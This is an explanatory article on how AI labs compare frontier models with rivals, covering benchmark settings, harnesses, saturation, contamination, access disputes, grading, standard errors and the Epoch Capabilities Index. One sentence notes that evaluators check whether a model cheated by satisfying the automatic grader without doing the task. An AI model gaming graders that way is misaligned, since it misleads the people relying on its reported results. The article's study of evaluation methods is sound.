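# Comparing frontier AI models with their rivals: how it is done, and when it should affect development decisions

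## What it means to compare a model with its rivals

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, regularly compare their systems with one another's. These systems are general-purpose language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. People in the field call the companies labs, and they call a model at or near the highest capability reached so far a frontier model. A lab's rivals are the other developers of frontier models, as well as the models those developers build.

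The simplest way to compare two models is to give them the same test and see which scores higher. But the score depends on many things besides the model, and it can be good evidence for one decision and poor evidence for another.

### How a score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. GPQA Diamond has 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. Whoever runs it must still write the instructions for each question, choose how randomly the model picks its words, send the questions to the model, and extract an answer letter from each response. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at four widely used programs for running this test in *Why benchmarking is hard* and found that their instructions and randomness settings varied. When Epoch tried different settings on one model, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread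 may be due to chance, which on 198 questions can move a score in that range by about three points either way.

On longer tasks, such as repairing a program or playing a game, a model works through a harness (some writers say scaffold), the surrounding software that provides its prompts, tools and memory and sets the rules for retrying after a failure. Reasoning effort is a separate setting that controls how much computation the model spends before it answers. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, reports results for one OpenAI model at six levels of effort. On ARC Prize's standard harness, the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. More effort did not always raise the score, since the model scored 35.2% with effort set to none, higher than at low effort. With a harness built around OpenAI's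 own memory features, its best result was 99.9%. Because scores for the same model on the same benchmark can vary this much, a comparison that gives only a model's name and its score omits most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

Evaluators also have to work to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test, which they call elicitation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit, does it. METR's staff first try the new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run each task in the main set six times. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough computation to finish, and whether it cheated by satisfying the automatic grader without doing the job. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks. An evaluator who skips the early steps will tend to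 report a score that is too low, and readers won't be able to tell from the score alone.

### What labs use comparisons for

Some comparisons exist to persuade customers and investors. METR's best-known product is a chart of the longest tasks each new model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors study the chart intensely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other on it.

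Labs also measure models to plan their research and releases, and for this purpose detailed results are more useful than an overall score. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* that its AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A research manager can use this to hand the monitoring to agents and keep engineers on the serving code. These figures describe only OpenAI's agents, but a lab planning its work often learns more from its own previous model than from another lab's.

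The remaining use is to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm, and how much it adds to what available models already make possible. Underrating one's own model is a more serious error here than in marketing, where it loses some sales, because a safety team that does so may release something dangerous. Risk assessors therefore want to know the most a model can do, and care less about whether two models were tested under identical conditions.

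A capability score can be useful for one decision but not for another. An example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch's standard for its employees. A lab could truthfully advertise its place at the top, but a research manager there would learn very little from it when deciding whether agents can take over a colleague's job, because a ranking doesn't measure whether a model is good enough for the job.

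### Tracking in private and comparing in public

In internal tracking, a lab measures its own or rivals' models for private use in planning. A public comparison is a published statement of how a model scores against its rivals. A lab chooses each separately, so it can do both, either one alone, or neither, though people often treat the two as the same thing.

A lab can track how its models compare with its rivals' and publish the results. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it published charts that plotted its models against Anthropic's on score and price. But Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that some of the graphs showed only OpenAI models.

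A lab can also track its rivals and keep the results to itself. Anthropic came close to this with research it let the nonprofit METR examine in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some internal measurements did become public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The assessment dealt with Anthropic's own progress, so it doesn't show how closely the company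 tracks its rivals.

A lab can also publish comparisons without tracking its rivals systematically. It can copy rivals' scores from their announcements into its launch table (the table of benchmark scores a developer publishes when it releases a model) without running the rivals' models or looking at the scores again. Or it can neither publish nor track, and rely on the news and on what its engineers happen to have tried.

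Outsiders can't tell the second choice from the fourth, so a launch table that leaves out rivals is weak evidence that the lab is ignoring them. A lab can also choose differently for different measures. For example, it might publish its coding scores but keep private its estimate of how fast its research is going.

### Who produces the comparisons

Labs produce many comparisons themselves, usually at launch. Several outside organisations run tests of their own, and each measures something different.

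- Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, takes other results from the benchmark makers' leaderboards, and combines them in the ECI as a measure of general capability. Its results do not always match the labs'. For a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs.
- Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out an index built from nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for a quarter.
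- Vals AI tests models on economically valuable work such as finance, software and cybersecurity, and runs every evaluation itself. On October 6, 2026, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* had Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 68.9%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.1%.
- ARC Prize measures how efficiently a model works out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve without instructions.
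- METR estimates a model's time horizon: the length of task, counted in the hours a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model itself may finish them much faster.
- Government institutes concentrate on dangerous capabilities. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute, which also developed Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations that, as METR (2026) notes, many others have adopted.

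### Why comparisons have to be redone

Benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models, some of them within months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how this happened to MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The best model scored 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and every frontier model since 2024 has scored between 88% and that limit. Differences within such a narrow range could easily be noise, and labs have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

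Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score that models seem able to reach. If the scores are close together but not near that limit, they call this stagnation, because a better model may still pull ahead. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. If R is the result, their index is exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when it is large. For a 198-question test on which the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best scores 90%, the index is about 0.86.

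By this measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. The exact share is less certain than the pattern. They replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate, which makes every standard error larger. With the true number of questions, the value in the example above falls from 0.86 to about 0.11. When they checked the effect of using the true number, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed.

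METR's test has no maximum score, so when models become too capable for it, their results become more uncertain instead of bunching near the top. Lee reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, and too few were left to show the limit of its ability. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In November it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes.

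The usual remedy is to write harder tasks, but it may not last. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, frontier models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra made its near-perfect score about six months later. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argues that much of the problem is how the tasks are scored. Many agent benchmarks record only a pass or a fail, even when the task produces a quantity, such as how much faster a program runs. Hu re-ran one such benchmark and found that models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on the quantity it left unscored. Scoring such quantities, where they exist, would keep some old benchmarks useful.

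Leaked questions raise a model's score without any gain in ability. Once a test's questions and answers are on the web, a model may be trained on them, and an agent with web search may find them during the test. Vals AI argues that scores on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, now depend more on memorised knowledge and leaked answers than on searching. Many evaluators therefore keep their questions private. Akhtar and colleagues found that privacy did little to slow saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. Even a private test will saturate once every leading model is good at the task.

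Keeping a test secret also doesn't stop a lab from training its model on similar material. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared this with the model's result on Witness, one researcher's private collection of puzzle games. On Witness, Opus 5 was statistically tied with two other models and had improved far less on its predecessor. Training on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3 would produce that pattern, but Anthropic has not explained the gain.

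So evaluators keep replacing their tests. Artificial Analysis lists 14 evaluations as "legacy", including GPQA Diamond. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of high-value professional work on which the best model scores 12%.

A lab that wants to know where its rivals stand therefore has to keep repeating the comparison. Before each one, it can ask which of its decisions the result could change. If it would release the same model on the same day with the same safeguards whatever the result, the comparison is perhaps useful for marketing, but for little else. But if learning that a rival was six months ahead would lead the lab to cut its safety testing short, the result matters a great deal, and so does the chance that it is wrong.

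## Testing a rival's model fairly

*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog post on how to read launch scores, describes a score as a function of four inputs: the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. A lab testing its own model controls all four and has had months to learn how they interact. When it tests a rival's model, it can use only the access the rival sells, and it knows less about which prompts and settings suit the model. Most mistakes in such a test lower the rival's score, so a lab that tests carelessly will tend to overestimate its lead.

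The tester first gets access to the model, then chooses which version to test, a harness and a reasoning effort. After running the tasks and grading the results, the tester works out how much of any difference could be due to chance and records what the runs cost.

### Getting access

Developers sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its replies. Almost anyone can open an account, but the supplier's terms limit how customers may use it. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its Claude models to build a competing product or service, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI's terms similarly ban using its models' output to develop competing models. A lab that only runs a test and records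 the score isn't building anything, but if it studies where Claude's answers beat its own model's and then trains its next model to close the gap, it at least comes close to breaking Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on July 29, 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*, and Wired broke the news on August 1. The Decoder, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared Claude with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation. An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of the terms. OpenAI called its use "industry standard" and the cut-off disappointing, The American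 Bazaar reports.

Anthropic also said that OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. So both companies accepted that a lab may measure a rival's model, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI had gone further. Their statements aren't enough to resolve this, because engineers can use the same answers from Claude to coding problems both to score Claude and to see what GPT-5 should do better. A lab can lower the risk of such a dispute by agreeing the purpose with the supplier in writing, running its tests from an account that its programmers don't use for their own work, and keeping the rival's replies out of its training data. But the supplier can still end the arrangement, perhaps just before a launch, when the comparison matters most.

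Two labs can also agree to give each other access. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on August 27, less than a month after the dispute became public. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards for the tests, which it doesn't do for ordinary customers. Each still knew its own models far better than the other's, and OpenAI said it was not aiming for an exact like-for-like comparison.

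The tester also risks leaking a private test, because every question passes through the supplier's servers. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own API often offers weaker data-security guarantees than the APIs of other companies hosting the same model, so evaluators may avoid it for private benchmarks. That choice exists mainly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. With a closed model, the tester can hold some questions back. If the rival's next model improves sharply on the questions already used but much less on those held back, the used ones have probably leaked.

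### Fixing the version

A model's name often covers more than one version. On the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*, the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 in September 2026. A version from October, whose name differs only by a date stamp, scored 78.1%. A tester who recorded only "V4.1 Flash" would not know which of the two to compare with. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* warns that the model a lab measured before launch may also differ from the one it sells, because late safety training or compression can change its behaviour. The remedy is to request a dated version if the supplier offers one, and to record the test date either way.

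Sometimes a model other than the one being tested answers. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in for Fable, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Counting those nine would have credited Fable with another model's work, but excluding them means the two scores cover different sets of tasks.

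Benchmarks also have versions, so scores copied from different sources may not be comparable. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that an Amazon team trained from an open-weight base. Chang and colleagues ran three other models themselves and took scores for six more from public sources, which they traced in an appendix. NVIDIA had reported a score of 58.3 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on Multi-challenge, a test of following instructions through a long conversation, but the benchmark owner's leaderboard listed 45.3. The owner had changed the grading model and 54 of the questions in February 2026, which may explain some of the 13-point difference. Chang and colleagues dropped any score published without its benchmark version, even if it came from the model's own developer. For one Mistral model, they therefore replaced the developer's 63.6 on a coding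 test with another lab's 57.9.

### Choosing the harness and the effort

On tasks with many steps, the choice of harness can affect scores more than the choice between two leading models. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model.

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which surprised the company. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the low score to how the harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some short notes. Once the history passed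 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of cutting it. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

That 38.3% can't be compared with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the leaderboard, which uses a different set of games. The public games seem to be easier, since Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the leaderboard, both with the official harness. If the improved score shrank in the same proportion, Sol would get about 22% on the leaderboard, but this is a rough guess.

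ARC Prize now reports both kinds of run. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's developer. Even with reasoning effort set to none, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter, far above its best score on the Standard harness. For this model, keeping earlier reasoning raised the score more than any increase in reasoning effort on each move.

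In November 2026 the choice of harness decided which company led:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |

The 79% comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and Mowshowitz's post on GPT-6.2 Astra quotes the 70.3% from ARC Prize. The 97.7% is Fable's entry on ARC Prize's leaderboard, which doesn't name a harness. It is probably an adapter score, because it is far above Fable's Standard score and GPT-6's entry on the same leaderboard matches its adapter result. On the Standard harness, Fable leads by almost nine points. With adapted harnesses, Astra leads by about two, but both scores are so close to the maximum that the result mostly shows that both models can play the games.

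The argument for a common harness is that it isolates the model. If each lab brings its own software, a higher score may reflect that software rather than the model. Epoch AI also warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. ARC Prize has a further reason, specific to its benchmark, which is that it wants to know how close models are to artificial general intelligence. It defines this as the ability to pick up any human skill as efficiently as a human does, and thinks a system with that ability should manage with a minimal interface.

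OpenAI argues for testing each model in its best harness because people never use the model in isolation. It trains and sells its models to keep their reasoning, so a harness that discards the reasoning doesn't test the product people buy. A common harness also may not be neutral. According to The Decoder, the main dispute when OpenAI published its July results was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features the Claude interface already had. If it had, testing both models in the same way would have favoured Claude.

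Some criticism of the adapted score goes too far. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is surely right that it relies on documented API features any developer can call. ARC Prize also documents both approaches in its open-source testing code. Developers can even improve the score of a model they didn't make. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the leaderboard, cleared every level with a harness that NVIDIA built.

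The choice of harness should depend on the decision. A research manager who wants to know whether a rival has trained a better model should use a common harness, after checking that it doesn't disable a feature that either model depends on. A safety team asking what a model could do for a skilled user needs the best harness it can find, and so does a customer choosing a product. For all of them, it is wrong to compare one model's score on a harness adapted to it with another model's score on a standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness as Sol.

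Reasoning effort raises a similar problem, made harder because each supplier defines its own effort labels. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI ran Astra at "xhigh" and compared it with Fable at its maximum setting. No common scale shows whether those are equivalent. Running each model at several levels and reporting all the results is safest, but a tester with early access may not have time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because the testing window was short. The 30.2% is therefore a score for one setting, and Opus 5 might have done better at another.

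Before using any of these results, a lab can try to reproduce a score that the rival published for its own model. If the lab gets 60% where the rival reported 75%, it should look for the cause before concluding that the rival exaggerated.

### Running the tasks

Many failures during a run don't reflect the model's ability. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, keeping everything else the same, and every model's score changed with the host. Some hosts refused requests when too many arrived at once. Others returned empty replies or cut answers off at a lower length limit than they advertised. Epoch retried each failed question up to three times before marking it wrong, which helps expose bad hosts but is a poor way to rate a model. In its regular evaluations, Epoch normally clears these errors before reporting a score.

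Testers can look for signs of these faults. If all the answers in a batch stop at the same length, there is probably a limit on output. If a model performs the same at different effort settings, the setting may never have reached it. In one case, Amazon's Bedrock service did not receive the effort setting that Epoch had sent through an intermediary, and GPT-OSS performed the same at all three levels. Epoch also found that hosts served a recent model noticeably worse than an established one. Comparisons made in the first days after a rival's launch, when a lab most wants them, are therefore less trustworthy.

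Even the choice of interface can lower a model's score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API instead of the older format that most suppliers accept. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test. A lab that sends every model's requests through the common format saves engineering work but may seriously underrate a rival.

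Some tasks never run properly. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of problems with its test machines. Leaving out the missing tasks raises the score if they are harder than average, and counting them as failures lowers it for a reason unrelated to the model. The tester should publish the number of tasks that ran and, when comparing two models, use only those that ran properly for both.

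Another problem with tests that use the live web is that pages change from week to week. Chang and colleagues block domains known to leak answers, and they treat their scores as comparable only within one testing period. They also found that how an agent manages its memory greatly affects its scores on these tests. Turning off the scratchpad where their model recorded its findings lowered the model's BrowseComp score by 10.7 points.

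### Grading the answers

A program can grade a multiple-choice test, though it may miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Open-ended work usually needs another language model as the judge, and some benchmarks also use one to play a character in the task. In Tau2-Bench, the successor to tau-bench, a model plays the customer the tested agent has to help.

Chang and colleagues measured how much the simulated customer affects scores by testing the same four models with three different Claude models playing the customer. They kept the tasks, tools and judge fixed. GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 57.0 on the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7 with Claude Sonnet 5. That was the largest change, but all four models scored highest with Sonnet 5 in every domain. The models' ranking was more stable than their scores, and it did not change in the telecom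 tasks. In retail, however, GLM-4.5-Air trailed another tested model, INTELLECT-3, by 11.4 points with Sonnet 4 and led it by 5.0 with Sonnet 5.

A rival's published score is of little use without the names of the judge model and any simulated user. The tester should use the same judge and simulated user for both models. If the judge comes from one of the companies being compared, regrading a sample with a judge from outside those companies, or with human graders, is also worthwhile.

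The rule for counting successes also matters. Some labs report pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts, while others report pass^k, the share it solves on every attempt. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, and its chance of solving it all five times is 0.7⁵, or 17%. OpenAI reported that Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial spreadsheets, which is a pass^5 score. Comparing it with a rival's one-attempt score on the same questions would unfairly favor the rival.

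### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose a model solves a fraction p of n tasks. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1−p)/n).

A range of about two standard errors either side of the score will contain the model's true success rate roughly 95% of the time. A score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 2.8 points. For a given number of tasks, the standard error is largest when the success rate is 50%. If tasks earn partial credit between 0 and 1, the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error, because partial marks vary less than all-or-nothing marks with the same average.

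When two models are tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, using a partial-credit measure. In the worst case, with a true score of 50% for both models, the standard errors are 4.5 points for Astra's 122 tasks and 4.7 for Fable's 113. The standard error of the difference is then about 6.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from Fable leading by 7 points to Astra leading by 18.

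But the two models attempted mostly the same tasks, so it is better to calculate the standard error from the difference between their marks on each task that both completed. If the standard deviation of those differences is s, the standard error of their average over n tasks is s/√n. This is usually smaller than the unpaired standard error because some tasks are hard for every model and others are easy for every model, and the subtraction removes that shared variation. With s at 0.3 and 113 shared tasks, the standard error is 2.8 points. The plausible range for Astra's lead is then about 0 to 11 points, which is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

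The standard deviation of 0.3 for the differences is an assumption, and checking it requires per-task marks. If each model's marks have a standard deviation of 0.4, the assumption requires a correlation of about 0.7 between the two models' marks. That correlation seems reasonable for two frontier models, but it could easily be lower.

The formulas don't account for the uncertainty from the nine tasks missing from Fable's score. If Astra scored 30 points above its own average on those nine, its average on the shared 113 would be 2.4 points lower than the published figure, and its lead would fall to 3.1 points. If it scored 30 points below its average on them, its lead would rise to 7.9 points. OpenAI could remove this uncertainty by publishing Astra's score on the 113 tasks alone. Adding more tasks would not solve the separate problem of the different effort settings.

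Pairing also reduces the number of tasks needed. In the worst case above, testing the models on separate sets of tasks would take about 635 per model to distinguish a 5.5-point lead from zero. A paired test with s at 0.3 would take about 115.

Repeating the same tasks averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't remove the effect of which tasks were chosen. The 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which many labs use as a test, has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Chang and colleagues found three published scores for one version of the Chinese model Qwen3.5: 92.9 from Red Hat AI, 90.4 from NVIDIA and 89.5 from the carmaker Li Auto. The spread is about one problem. All three companies used the same exam, so the spread must come from randomness in the answers, differences in setup, or both. A lab whose model scored 91 could claim to be ahead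 of Qwen3.5 or behind it, depending on which score it used for comparison.

Treating related tasks as independent makes the standard error too small. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, each game has several levels, and a model that misunderstands the game's rules will probably fail many of them. The tester should therefore calculate the standard error across games rather than levels.

### Recording what it cost

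A score reported without its cost can hide a large difference in how the models were used. OpenAI said that Astra achieved its lead on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task. List prices can't explain this gap. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens (units of text) of input and $50 per million of output. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less, or $8 and $40, the same prices Mowshowitz gives for Fable 5.2. Nearly all of the twentyfold gap must therefore come from how many tokens each model used and how much of that was reused text billed at a discount. Fable was running at its maximum effort, and it might have scored almost as well at a lower setting for far less money. The 5% figure fairly describes those two runs but is weak evidence of what a customer would save.

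The tester should record the tokens used as well as the bill. A lower effort setting doesn't always mean a smaller bill. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost $38,166 at low effort and $26,098 at maximum effort, where it also scored far higher.

Cost also limits how carefully anyone can test. At the prices ARC Prize lists, running GPT-6 Astra once at all six effort levels on both harnesses came to about $360,000. Few testers can spend that much on each rival, and a lab with a limited budget will be tempted to run its own model at many settings and each rival's at only one. Choosing its own model's best run would then give that model an advantage even if the models were equally good.

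## Turning scores into a lead or a lag

A lab that wants to know whether it is ahead of its rivals, and by how long, usually has no single fair test to rely on. The models have been tested on different benchmarks, some so easy that every recent model scores near the top and others so hard that most score near zero. To estimate its lead or lag, the lab first places all the models on one scale, then converts the distance between them into time.

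### The model behind the ECI

The ECI, Epoch AI's single capability score, borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Item response theory gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI, with models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

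score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A much weaker model scores near 0% and a much stronger one near 100%. The curve is almost flat at both ends, so models of different capability get nearly the same score there.

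The slope sets how wide the useful middle is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4 but differ in slope:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Rise in capability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

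The same ten-point gap in capability shows up as 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so averaging raw score gaps across benchmarks is not a sound way to measure a lead.

C, D and α can't be observed directly, so Epoch estimates them by finding the values that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and minimised the squared errors in the predicted scores. Epoch now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, and publishes the average with a 90% credible interval. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the ECI's steady rise over time isn't built into the method.

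The equation depends only on α(C − D), so its predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Whoever builds the scale therefore has to choose its zero and unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 165 doesn't mean a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5.

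### Two models with one benchmark in common

Suppose models A and B have both taken a coding test with difficulty 145 and slope 0.2. A scored 90% and B scored 92%. Solving the equation for capability gives

C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α,

where p is the score. On this test A comes out at 156.0 and B at 157.2, so B leads by 1.2 points.

But the test is nearly too easy for both of them. Two more percentage points would raise B's estimated capability by about 1.5, whereas the same gain around a score of 50% would raise it by only 0.4. A little luck on the coding test could therefore double B's lead or erase it.

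Each model has also taken a harder test that the other hasn't. A scored 40% on a science test with difficulty 160 and slope 0.1, which implies a capability of 155.9, in line with its coding result. B scored 65% on a maths test with difficulty 155 and slope 0.1, which implies 161.2, four points above its coding result. A least-squares fit with these difficulties and slopes gives B a capability of 160.6, which predicts scores of 96% in coding and 64% in maths, both fairly close to the real ones. The estimate is close to the maths result because B is on the steep part of that test's curve, where an error in capability produces a large error in the predicted score. B now leads by 4.6 points, mostly because of a test that A never took.

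This works only because other models have taken both the maths test and some of the other benchmarks, so their scores determine the test's difficulty. If only B had taken it, the fit could match any score by adjusting the difficulty, and the score would provide no information about B.

The calculation also assumes that there is only one kind of capability to measure, but B may just be unusually good at maths. Ho and colleagues found this sort of specialisation in real models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, who found that the strongest pattern in benchmark scores after general capability was "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with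 weak vision and maths. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single capability number explained 81% of the variation on average.

### From points to months

The simplest conversion divides the gap by the speed of progress. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So

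lag in months = 12 × gap in points / 14,

and a gap of 3 points is about 2.6 months. Among the leading non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the rate was only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same gap would be six months.

The alternative is to find when a model first reached the trailing model's score. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, came out on April 7, 2026 and has an ECI of 150.9. The best model at the time was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6. Dividing the 7.7-point gap by the rate gives a lag of 6.6 months. Looking back gives 4.6 months, because the first closed model to score at least 150.9, Gemini 3 Pro, came out that long before GLM-5.1. The look-back lag is shorter because the top score rises in steps as labs release new models. The previous leader, GPT-5 Pro, scored just below GLM-5.1, and Gemini 3 Pro then scored two points above it.

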